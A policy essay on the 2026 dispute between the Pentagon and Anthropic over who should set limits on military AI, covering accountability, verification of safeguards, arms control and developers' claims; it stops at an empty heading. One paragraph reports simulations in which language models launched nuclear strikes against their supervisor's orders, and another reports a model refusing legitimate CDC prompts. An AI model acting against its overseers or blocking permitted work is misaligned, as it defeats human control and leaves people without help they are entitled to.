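Pentagon officials accept that there should be limits on AI in war, but they think the people who fight wars and build weapons should set them. In court, the Pentagon made a narrower argument about supply chains. A week after the ban on Claude, Emil Michael said in a podcast interview, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), that his department was developing procedures for each kind of situation. It would tolerate more mistakes from a laser aimed at a drone than from a weapon used in a crowded area. He objected to a company having a say in those procedures.

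Supporters of this view give five main reasons. Some concern who is entitled to decide and others concern who would decide well, so they need different kinds of evidence.

### Accountability

American officers take orders from an elected president and spend money that an elected Congress grants. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was not elected and would not face a court martial if Claude picked the wrong target. The America First Policy Institute made this argument the centre of its brief supporting the government. O'Neill (2026) writes in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that decisions about fighting must stay with "constitutionally accountable officials" and cannot depend on a "private permission structure". After Judge Lin's ruling, Thayer repeated that the terms of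 war belong to "those most accountable to the American people".

Anthropic accepts that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but the two disagree over whether a condition of sale is a military decision. Michael Horowitz, who drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, explained the Pentagon's thinking in Big Technology Podcast's *Pentagon Insider* (2026). In the Pentagon's view, when Lockheed sells it a fighter or a missile, Lockheed doesn't get to say which countries the Pentagon may use it against. Anthropic sees AI as a service that it keeps updating and therefore has to stay involved in.

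The Lockheed comparison is stronger against a company that wants to approve individual operations, because that company would be taking part in command. It is weaker against Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic's usage policy describes forbidden uses as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A ban on those grounds is more like an aircraft maker's load limit than a choice of enemy. The Pentagon's complaint is stronger against the ban on mass surveillance, which depends less on what Claude can do reliably.

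Accountability is also a reason to put other bodies above the Pentagon. Congress is elected and could forbid both uses by statute. Michael accepted this on the podcast: "If Congress wants to act, great." Defence researchers have no democratic authority except what elected leaders and their appointees delegate to them.

Accountable officials can agree to a limit, as the Pentagon did when it signed its 2025 contract with both bans in force. So accountability gives the Pentagon a very strong claim to stop dealing with a supplier, but a much weaker claim to force it to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

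### The right to decide and the ability to decide well

Authority and expertise don't always go together, though judges often treat them as if they do. Judges defer to the executive on national security partly because they assume that it acts with both "expertise and democratic accountability", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026). A new defence secretary has full authority over a missile shield on his first day, before he has read any test reports. An engineer who has spent years studying how Claude fails might be the best person to ask whether it would mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but has no right to decide whether the Army uses it.

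Even if the Pentagon were shown to have judged badly, its authority would not pass to a company. Winning an election also does not make an official better at reading test data. Someone who relies only on accountability can therefore admit that officials sometimes decide badly and still say the decision is theirs, but would need evidence to claim that officials know best or care most about getting it right.

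### Knowledge of the threat and the mission

A commander knows what the enemy can do, why a mission matters and how a weapon performed in trials, and much of this is secret. A supplier sees very little of it. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The version for national security customers gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. It also does not run or supervise the Pentagon's tests of new models. A company in this position could only guess whether a particular strike was reasonable.

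A developer's ignorance of its customers' work can get in their way. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an incident the government's lawyers raised repeatedly. Anthropic had built the model for the general public and had not anticipated what these specialists needed. It worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix, but troops might not have time to wait for a similar one.

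But somebody also has to know how the model behaves, and the Pentagon does not obviously know more about that than the company that trained it. Horowitz said Anthropic was "not wrong" that its technology was unready for autonomous weapons. An engineer building such a weapon would normally train an algorithm on specialised data for one narrow job, such as recognising Russian tanks or Chinese fighters, and would want it to behave much more predictably than Claude does. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone footage with AI. He wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings" (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). The two sides hardly disagreed about the present state of the technology, since even Michael told his podcast hosts that a system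 posing a real risk to civilians was not ready to launch.

Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that it knows its missions and can learn over time how a model fails by testing it, while a developer cannot learn military secrets by asking. When an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the contractor through which the Pentagon gets Claude, about the model's part in the raid on Venezuela, Michael took the question as an attempt to obtain classified information. This is a good reply only if the testing is thorough and the testers report their findings honestly.

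### Cases that nobody can list in advance

When Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found that Anthropic's contract had "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", he told the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026). One banned use was planning a strike with missiles or bombs. He negotiated by putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and only a laser under AI control can react in time. Anthropic agreed to an exception, and Michael then raised missiles.

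His missile example involves Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in orbit. It runs roughly as follows:

1. China launches a hypersonic missile at the United States. The defenders have 90 seconds before it separates and releases decoys. At five times the speed of sound, it would cover around 150 kilometres in that time.
2. Software has to tell the warhead from the decoys and the body of the missile.
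3. It then has to choose a weapon that suits the missile's path.
4. An interceptor fires from orbit.

A person could not sort the objects and choose among them in time, and might not be able to tell them apart by eye. Michael considers the risk low because the engagement happens in space and the target is a weapon on its way to hit Americans. That is true if the shot misses, but firing at a harmless space launch by mistake would be much more serious, so the software would also need to be very good at recognising an attack.

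A flat ban on autonomous weapons would forbid the interception. A ban that officers could lift by phoning the supplier would be nearly as bad, since they could easily spend the 90 seconds finding the right person. But a ban with a written exception for missile defence would allow the interception, and Anthropic says it offered one. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes the company's spokesman as saying that every draft contract would have let its models "support missile defense and similar uses". He called it "patently false" that Amodei had told officials to ask permission in the middle of an attack. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

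The two accounts are closer than they sound. On the podcast, Michael said that Anthropic had granted an exception for the missile, and he quoted Amodei as saying "just call me if you need another exception". If so, the phone call was for cases that the negotiators had not yet covered. The missile is therefore a poor example of a case nobody could foresee, because Michael foresaw it and Anthropic allowed it. It may also have little to do with Claude, since an interceptor would run on specialised software if Horowitz is right about how engineers build such weapons.

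Michael's main worry is the cases nobody has foreseen. He told Anthropic that he could not know every exception "for a three-million-person department". A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The argument is serious and familiar in law. A precise rule is easy to check but can give absurd results in situations its drafters did not imagine. A broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, handles new situations better but leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. Allowing "any lawful use" would leave new cases mostly to the law of war, which contains many such standards.

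Yet the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 is a general rule with exceptions written in advance, and the exception for supervised weapons that defend bases nearly covers Michael's laser. Officials settle these questions before they field a weapon, so nobody has to make a phone call during a battle. A contract could work the same way, with agreed classes of permitted use, a quick procedure for adding new ones and standing permission to shoot down incoming weapons. The Pentagon might still refuse to ask a company for exceptions, but its objection would then be about authority and have little to do with the difficulty of predicting the future.

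Michael was right to want the 25 pages of prohibitions gone, because nobody could run a war around them. But by the end of the talks, Anthropic had given up most of them and was defending two. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote on February 26 that the military wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Michael was thinking further ahead and wanted a partner for autonomous systems because "someday it'll be real", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. His argument is fairly strong for a 20-year contract but weaker for the two-year agreement he was renegotiating, which the parties could have revised as the technology improved.

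### The interest in weapons that work

Commanders also have their own reasons to be careful. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the public tends to underestimate how cautiously the American military treats new technology. "Commanders want their missions to succeed," she said in SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. To Toner, success means being able to kill on a large scale while avoiding friendly fire, civilian deaths and misidentified targets. Horowitz similarly said that troops want reliable weapons more than anybody, because unreliable ones get them killed.

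This argument is persuasive about faults that endanger the user, because soldiers don't need an inspector to tell them that a drone which turns back towards its own side is defective. It is less persuasive when other people bear the harm. Commanders have reasons to spare civilians, including the law, their allies and their own consciences, but the aims on Toner's list can conflict. Suppose a program flags a vehicle as hostile once its confidence passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more enemy vehicles but also mistakenly flags more farmers' trucks. A commander whose troops are under fire has good reason to lower it, even though this puts farmers at greater risk.

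Michael's remarks on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan show the same conflict. He complained that the old rules of engagement put American soldiers at risk by requiring a legal understanding of every minute on the battlefield, and he welcomed the decision to relax them. He may be right about those rules, but his concern was for the troops, who can see a limit that protects someone else as a mere nuisance.

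Surveillance is harder still to fit into the argument, because spying on the wrong American does not put a soldier in danger. Michael answered that domestic surveillance is not the Pentagon's business: "We're not the FBI." Even if that is a fair description of the department's mission, it does not give a commander the kind of personal stake he has in a reliable missile.

The people who approve a weapon also have somewhat different incentives from the people who will use it. An infantry officer suffers if a drone fails, while a senior official in Washington, who reports to Hegseth each month on the speed of deployment, has a more immediate reason to field it.

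### Dependence on a supplier

Until recently, Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified work. The Anthropic executive's question about the Venezuela raid made Pentagon leaders realise how vulnerable they were in relying on one model. Michael recalled asking what would happen if the software went down or "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one", according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). He turned to OpenAI, xAI and Google, and said he wanted all the suppliers on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

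Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, turn this worry into a general theory. By "decision sovereignty" they mean that a state keeps control of six things: which AI outputs may inform which actions, which model handles which task, which version is in use, what the system refuses to do, what it logs, and who gives final approval. They describe five ways in which a supplier can shape military choices without giving an order:

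- It can build its own restrictions into the model or the contract.
- It can change the model's behaviour through updates.
- It can threaten to withdraw the model, or raise the price.
- It can leave the customer unable to find out why the model refused something.
- It can become so convenient that users adapt their habits and expectations to its product.

Wei and Shu propose that commercial models produce only analysis. State-owned software would choose among the models, apply the state's own rules, send difficult cases to human reviewers and keep the records. If a supplier left, the state could replace its model and keep the rest of the system.

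Wei and Shu have not tested this design, and they withhold parts of it as trade secrets, so it is hard to say how well it would work. Replacing a model also takes more work than it might seem, because each model fails in its own way and needs new testing. But they seem right on the basic point that an army has a problem if it cannot fight when a company changes its mind, even if the company had good reasons.

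However, the proposed remedy does not require "any lawful use" terms. If the Pentagon could easily replace Claude, it could leave Anthropic's two bans in the contract and use another model for work they prohibit. Holding every supplier to the same unrestricted terms protects the Pentagon against a refusal, but it also removes all the developers' limits at once.

Wei and Shu would also bar the Pentagon from letting a model's output directly trigger the use of force. An authorised person or institution would have to approve it first. Read literally, this rule would exclude a model that launches the interceptor in Michael's 90-second example, so the goal of state control conflicts here with the separate goal of fast autonomous weapons.

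### Disagreement among the experts

Leaving the limits to defence experts is harder when they disagree. In May 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". His superior, Hegseth, had put speed first in the January Department of War strategy.

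Bradley did not reject battlefield AI or ask for outside control of it. His senior enlisted adviser and his head of purchasing mostly described AI as a way to relieve people of routine work. When a reporter asked about Bradley's remarks, an unnamed Pentagon official instead described tools for finding and striking targets faster. Toner thinks the military uses AI in both ways. Bradley and Hegseth still differ on how much confidence to require before fielding a weapon, which is the main thing a safeguard has to settle.

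Many retired officers and former officials supported Anthropic in court, but most took no position on its red lines. In March, 22 former service secretaries and senior officers made two arguments to Lin's court, neither of which depends on whether the red lines are wise. They said Hegseth was misusing his authority for "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership", as Newsday (2026) reported. They also warned that sudden uncertainty about a widely used tool could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers.

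The briefs in the D.C. Circuit were similar. Former service secretaries called the designation an extraordinary and dangerous step for the military's civilian leaders, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026). Former national security officials called it "purely pretextual" in a brief excerpted in the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses, and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. In that passage they defended Anthropic's freedom to draw red lines without endorsing the ones it drew.

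A letter to Congress from more than two dozen former officials, academics and technology policy specialists went further, saying that Anthropic's positions were "not fringe positions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*. The signatories called a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons "consistent with the laws of armed conflict", a modest claim, since the law can allow a ban without requiring one. They also asked Congress to write clear policies on both subjects, so they were not proposing to leave the matter to Anthropic. They included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director and retired general who had also joined the March brief, but also a law professor and the head of a teachers' union, so the letter is not a survey of military opinion.

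Shanahan endorsed the red lines more directly, calling them "reasonable". His view carries some weight because he might have been expected to take the other side. He was running Project Maven in 2018 when employee protests led Google to drop out, and he says he has more sympathy for Anthropic now than he had for Google then. But he is one retired general, and the long list of former officials in the court files supports the red lines less than it seems to.

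Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that armed forces always contain disagreement and settle it through the chain of command. Bradley can argue for his advice, but then he must carry out lawful orders. Retired officers no longer have any authority. If every dissenting expert could reopen a decision, each headquarters might fight under its own limits, and a supplier could pick whichever general agreed with it.

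This argument is convincing about who has the right to decide, but it gives much less reason to think the decision will be a good one. If Hegseth overrules a cautious admiral, his decision settles which policy to follow without providing any new evidence about whether the weapon is reliable.

In practice, "leaving it to the experts" means giving the final word to political appointees such as Hegseth and Michael, a former Uber executive who joined the Pentagon in May 2025. One argument for this arrangement is that voters can hold the president responsible for the people he appoints. But the commanders, engineers and testers below them have most of the specialised knowledge, and it helps only if they can report bad news. Hegseth, who counts testing among the barriers to adopting AI, has promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's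 *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some of those barriers may well deserve that approach. But testers who hear this have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and officials would then decide without the knowledge that was supposed to make them the best judges.

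## The case for safeguards that outsiders can check

Someone can accept that the Pentagon should write the limits on its own weapons and still want outsiders to check that it keeps them. On this view, who writes the limits matters less than whether outsiders can tell that the Pentagon has kept them. Similarly, a company's directors prepare its accounts and an outside auditor examines them, partly because the directors gain if the accounts make the business look healthier than it is.

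The argument has three premises:

- The armed force that uses an AI system often gains by loosening the limits on it.
- Secrecy hides many of the resulting errors from people who might object.
- AI systems fail in ways that their users do not foresee.

Supporters conclude that the user's assurance is not enough. They want an independent check by someone who neither answers to the user nor gains from the result.

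### Why the user's word is weak evidence

Users can loosen a limit without changing its wording. In June 2026, five rights groups filed the Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) in Anthropic's San Francisco case. It cites a press report that the Israeli military lowered its threshold for calling someone in Gaza a militant so that its AI programs would find more people to bomb. The claim comes from an unnamed military source. If the claim is right, a rule against targeting anyone but militants could have stayed in force while protecting fewer and fewer people.

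The incentive is strongest where a limit protects civilians or people under surveillance, and not the user's own troops.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice whether officials are applying their safeguards properly. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review in Directive 3000.09, which was by then more than six years old. In January 2023, an official would not tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since, according to Human Rights Watch. From these answers, outsiders could not tell whether the United States had built nothing that needed the review or officials had placed borderline weapons in the exempt classes.

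*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI models invent facts and perform worse in conditions unlike their training, and that engineers often cannot explain such a failure or rule out another. It also describes experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. Some models escalated suddenly, and in a later set of experiments some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The models are several generations old and were playing a game, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would do this in a real headquarters. But they show that a model can act in ways its operators neither wanted nor expected.

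An assurance from officials that they kept a limit may be weak evidence that they did. Suppose they would say they had kept it 99 times in 100 when they had, and 90 times in 100 when they had not. Hearing them say so should then raise the odds that they kept it by only a tenth, for example from 3:1 to 3.3:1. They need not be lying in those 90 cases, because they may not know that anything went wrong.

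Outsiders may not foresee every failure either. Unforeseen failures are a good reason for thorough testing and honest records, but a less direct reason for outside inspection. Outsiders' main advantage is that they can look for faults without having promised to deliver the weapon by a certain date.

So the premises justify doubting the user's word. To justify outside inspection, supporters also need to show that an inspector would find things the user would miss or not report, and that the inspection would be worth the delay and the risk to secrets. Whether they can show this might well differ between a missile shield and a program that ranks targets in a city.

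It seems too strong to say, as some supporters do, that a limit nobody else can check is not a safeguard at all. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), who propose a treaty against autonomous weapons, note in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers even though those bans include no compliance measures. But these bans may be unusually easy to check, because a blinding laser leaves blinded soldiers who can testify to its use, while a drone strike can look the same from the ground whether a person or a program picked the target.

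### Four conditions for a check

Verification means establishing from evidence, and not from the user's word alone, that a safeguard exists and that the user kept to it. It requires four things:

1. A claim precise enough to be false. "We use AI responsibly" is not precise enough, but "this drone cannot fire without a signal from its operator" is.
2. Evidence that would differ if the claim were false. A photograph of the drone is no help if a drone that fires on its own looks identical.
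3. A checker with access to that evidence and independence from the user.
4. A consequence for failure, such as a penalty for an officer or the loss of permission to use the weapon.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 met all four. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Their warheads differed, so experts developed a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. The claim was that a given missile was not an SS-20, and the neutron reading would have been different if it was. American inspectors could take the reading themselves. If they found cheating, the United States could leave the treaty, as it did in 2019 over a different Russian missile. That consequence is rather unsatisfactory, because leaving the treaty also ends the limit that was violated.

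Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI offers anything like the neutron reading. No instrument can yet show, to the satisfaction of experts on all sides, that a model will not do something catastrophic. A rule about what a model will do is therefore much harder to check than a rule about what people have already done with it.

A safeguard can easily meet some of the conditions and not others. A newspaper reporter is independent of the Pentagon but has no access to its classified records. The Pentagon's testers have that access but work for the defence secretary. Directive 3000.09 calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and for putting the department's AI ethical principles into practice. It also requires that "relevant personnel" be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources. The Pentagon therefore accepts much of the case for checkable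 rules, but under the directive its own staff do the checking.

### Two rules compared

The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A blunter rule might be "no strike without a logged approval by a named officer". The two rules differ greatly in how well they meet the four conditions.

| Condition | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "No strike without a logged approval" |
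|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | Nobody has agreed on what "appropriate" means | Precise, once the rule defines a strike and an approval |
| Telling evidence | Plans, training records and testimony, all open to argument | A strike with a missing, late or altered entry |
| Checker | Someone expert enough to second-guess a commander | Anyone with access to the log and the record of strikes |
| Consequence | Hard to impose while people dispute whether anyone broke the rule | Easier, because a named officer has to answer for each approval |

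Neither rule by itself provides an independent inspector or a penalty. Someone still has to appoint the inspector and decide what happens to an officer who breaks either rule.

The rule on human judgment is deliberately vague. According to Tan, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings, which is a reasonable position.

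But the vagueness makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt for them one by one, the commander could say he exercised appropriate judgment when he launched the swarm. A critic who agreed with him on every fact could still say he broke the rule, because his judgment covered the formation and ended when it broke up.

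Whether the log rule would settle the question depends on how it defines an approval. It would if each vehicle required a separate approval, but if one approval could cover a "target group", the same argument would start again. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann noticed a similar gap in the Pentagon's definition of selecting a target. They asked whether an operator had to move a cursor over the target, or could "just say 'Go'" when the machine offered only one group.

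Gubrud and Altmann came closest to proposing such a rule. Their treaty would require an accountable operator and an accountable commander for every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and national laws would set penalties for violations. Altmann (2024) develops the idea in *Verification Is Possible*. The armed force would keep a sealed record of each attack, and an international body would hold a code it could use to detect any later tampering. The body could ask for the record months later, either at random or because something looked suspicious. For example, a drone might have reacted too fast for a person to be involved, or a swarm might have split into more groups than the available operators could control.

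Altmann would check attacks after the fact because he thinks checking the weapon in advance is practically impossible. The same drone can attack with or without a person's command, depending on its software, and an army could load different software as soon as the inspectors left. Tan gives an example of how little can be learned from the hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive says an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

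The log rule's main weakness is that it records approvals but not the reasoning behind them. According to press reports that the rights groups cite, Israeli soldiers in Gaza spent only seconds on each target that AI had selected, and sometimes checked only that the person was male. A complete log of those approvals, each with an officer's name, would still satisfy the rule. The groups also cite an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed faulty automated advice that they could have checked. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate scrutiny is called automation bias. Witnesses also warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough when AI leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

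The log may not even prove who gave the approval. Gubrud and Altmann admit it is hard to show that a command came from a particular person. They suggest filming the operator's hands on the controls and giving each officer a personal key.

The rule would also put an army at a military disadvantage. Once a drone loses its radio link, an officer can no longer approve its targets, and jamming is common in modern war. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets with no link to an operator. An army that followed the log rule strictly could use such a drone only against targets that an officer had approved before launch. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells when people cannot react in time, provided that a person supervises the defences and they never target people. They do not propose a similar exemption for attack.

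To prevent hasty approvals, Gubrud and Altmann would require a commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. This would make approval a more meaningful check, but a slower one. The military could still save time in some cases. If a program finds in a minute a missile launcher that analysts would have needed a day to find, and an officer then spends 20 minutes checking it, the military has followed the law and still saved most of a day. The rights groups therefore go too far when they conclude that the military can have the extra speed only by disregarding the law, because proper legal assessment of each target would use up much of the time that AI saves. Their argument is much stronger against a headquarters that approves hundreds of targets a day with a handful of officers.

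A law can also combine the two rules. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds features that a weapon must have. Besides the targeting records, these include a way for the operator to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and enough data for its controllers to monitor it. An inspector can test whether a stop button works without deciding what counts as good judgment. The broad standard would still apply to a commander whose weapon had all these features but who used them carelessly.

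### Who makes the argument

AI researchers and rights groups both argue against leaving users to vouch for themselves, but they mean different things by it.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory but write in their own names, call for "rigorous multi-party verification" of military AI. They complain that present commitments on AI mostly leave each party to verify itself. They want states to agree on which parts of a system others may inspect, such as its code, training data and logs, and on how to protect the rest. Fujimoto and Benz consider human oversight critical until states can agree on exactly which capabilities to ban.

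They are writing about checks between countries, and do not propose that Congress or an American inspector should check the Pentagon. Their reason for distrusting self-verification also applies within the United States, but the practical problems differ. An American inspector with a security clearance is much less of a threat to secrets than a Chinese one, but might have former colleagues at the Pentagon and so be less suspicious of it than China's government would be.

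The rights groups filed two briefs in Judge Lin's court, in March and June 2026, supporting neither side. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) quotes Michael De Dora of Access Now, one of the groups, as saying that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves the safe or lawful use" of AI-assisted targeting. The groups want the law of war to provide that definition, and in June they asked Lin to state that this law bound both parties, whatever their views on military AI.

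The groups did not ask her to appoint inspectors. Still, if neither party may define lawful use, it is hard to see why either party's word should settle whether a use was lawful. The groups also consider Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons inadequate, because an officer can approve every strike, as the red line requires, and still be a "rubber stamp". They would presumably make the same objection to a rule that required only logging.

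### Checkable rules can be trivial rules

Officials who know that an inspector will count approvals have a reason to produce approvals. AI rules in general raise the same worry, because what is easiest to measure is not always what is most dangerous. Inspectors might be able to monitor very large computing projects, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A limit on very large models could be easy to verify and still have no effect on the software that steers a drone into a truck.

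More elaborate rules have the same problem. Some researchers want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An inspector could then check that the developer followed it, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this protects people only if the safety case is good.

The best reply is for an inspector to check the whole log by computer and use the results to pick 50 approvals for close review. For each one, she could see what the officer had on screen and how long he looked at it, and ask him why he thought the target was lawful. Reviewers would sometimes disagree about the answers. But an officer who approved a strike after four seconds would have to explain why he decided so quickly, and officers who knew about the reviews would probably take longer.

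### Inspectors can leak secrets or lose their independence

Fujimoto and Benz accept that inspection can expose weaknesses to an enemy. The danger is greater if governments want results soon, because the tools that let inspectors check AI without seeing much of it are immature. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, quick verification of a safety case would probably require inspectors to read the developer's code. Militaries would be reluctant to show foreign inspectors sensitive code, such as the code that distinguishes missiles from decoys.

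This is a strong objection to foreign inspection of current weapons, but a weaker one to inspection by cleared inspectors from the same country, or to checks that reveal a single fact, as the neutron detector did. Delaying the release of records also weakens the objection. Altmann would leave them in the armed force's custody until they no longer matter to the fighting.

Loss of independence is harder to prevent, because an inspector depends on the people she inspects for access, and often for her budget or her next job. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against a capable enemy, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A weak inspector may be worse than none, because her approval reassures people who would otherwise have stayed suspicious. Separate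 funding, fixed terms of office and a second inspector who reports to somebody else would help.

### Rivals accept no such checks

The recent history of arms control is discouraging. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz think arms control will probably be even harder for military AI, since software is intangible, changes quickly and often has civilian uses. By 2024, more than 100 states had called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Altmann, but the main negotiating forum works by consensus and 10 states were opposed.

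This objection is very strong against a treaty but much weaker against domestic checks, because Congress does not need China's permission to inspect the Pentagon. Checks before fielding would slow down only the United States, as a defender of the Pentagon can point out, but a review of sealed records a year after a strike does not slow the fighting.

Rivals might also come to want some checks out of self-interest, because each side has reason to fear that the other's machines will start a fight by accident. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may wish to prove to each other that their drones keep a human in the loop, possibly using special chips. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which concerns the same kind of chip, says that stopping an army from swapping out the chip once a conflict starts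 is "a very difficult problem".

Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful, arguing in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that the risk of detection should be enough to deter cheating. This might work in peacetime or in a small war, when a government cares about its reputation, but a government that expects to lose its capital within a week is unlikely to worry about what inspectors might report a year later.

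### Every check ends in trusting somebody

Inspectors have to trust the device that recorded a log, and the public has to trust the inspectors. Even Altmann's scheme, which uses mathematics to expose tampering, would need a "trusted intermediary" to hold the codes if states used it before they had a treaty. A defender of the Pentagon could fairly ask why people should trust this intermediary more than an American general.

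Outsiders need not trust any one checker very much, as long as the checkers are unlikely to fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss one violation in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one violation in 125. But if they all rely on the same log and somebody has falsified it, they will all be wrong together, and the second and third checkers will add no protection.

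Checkers therefore need different sources of evidence as well as different employers. One could read the approval logs while another interviews survivors and examines the site of the strike. Insiders are another source, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as widely applicable. A sergeant might see an officer approve 80 targets during a coffee break, which no log would show, but he will need protection to report it.

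## The rival claims of developers and legislatures

Inspectors can check whether an armed force has kept to a limit, but somebody still has to choose the limit. If defence officials should not choose it alone, the main alternatives are the companies that build the models and the legislatures that pay for the weapons.

### What Amodei claims for developers

On February 27, hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, Dario Amodei defended the company's two red lines in a television interview (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He said Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted, and he gave different reasons for refusing each of the other two.

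Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons rests mostly on reliability. AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has yet removed, so a weapon that fires without human involvement might shoot a civilian, or an American soldier, whom a person would have recognised. Amodei thinks the company that makes a model is "a good judge" of what the model can do reliably. He does not rule out such weapons permanently, because the United States may need them if adversaries build them. He says Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon develop prototypes in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start.

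Amodei argues that surveillance law has not caught up with the technology. The government can legally buy data private firms have collected about Americans, such as their locations and political affiliations. The data was of limited use when nobody could read it all, but a model could combine it into a profile of each person. Amodei thinks Congress needs to update the law, and that the courts' reading of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, is also out of date.

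He also worries about who would control a very large autonomous force. Armies rely on soldiers to use their common sense, and some soldiers will refuse a plainly criminal order. If one person coordinated ten million drones, nobody else would be in a position to refuse. Better engineering would not solve this problem, since even perfectly reliable drones would obey a criminal order. A developer may be right to raise the problem but has no special expertise in how a democracy should divide command of its army.

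In his emails to Emil Michael, Amodei distinguished between judging how a model behaves and judging a military operation, and claimed only the first role for Anthropic. The distinction is useful but hard to maintain. Suppose a model correctly tells ambulances from troop carriers 95% of the time. The developer may well be the best source for that figure, but whether it is good enough depends on where the weapon will be used and what happens if nobody fires. It might be enough against ships on the open sea and far too low in a city. So "Claude is not reliable enough" is partly a technical finding and partly a judgment about acceptable risk. Amodei's expertise gives the Pentagon a strong reason to ask Anthropic for its error rates, but a weaker one to let Anthropic decide which rates are acceptable.

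The interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, raised the comparison with aircraft makers. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, whereas the computing power used for AI models doubles every four months. This is a fair reason to listen to developers now, but it becomes less convincing as the Pentagon gains experience with the models. Amodei agreed that a company and the Pentagon could not keep arguing about such limits indefinitely.

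### Why a developer's limits are fragile

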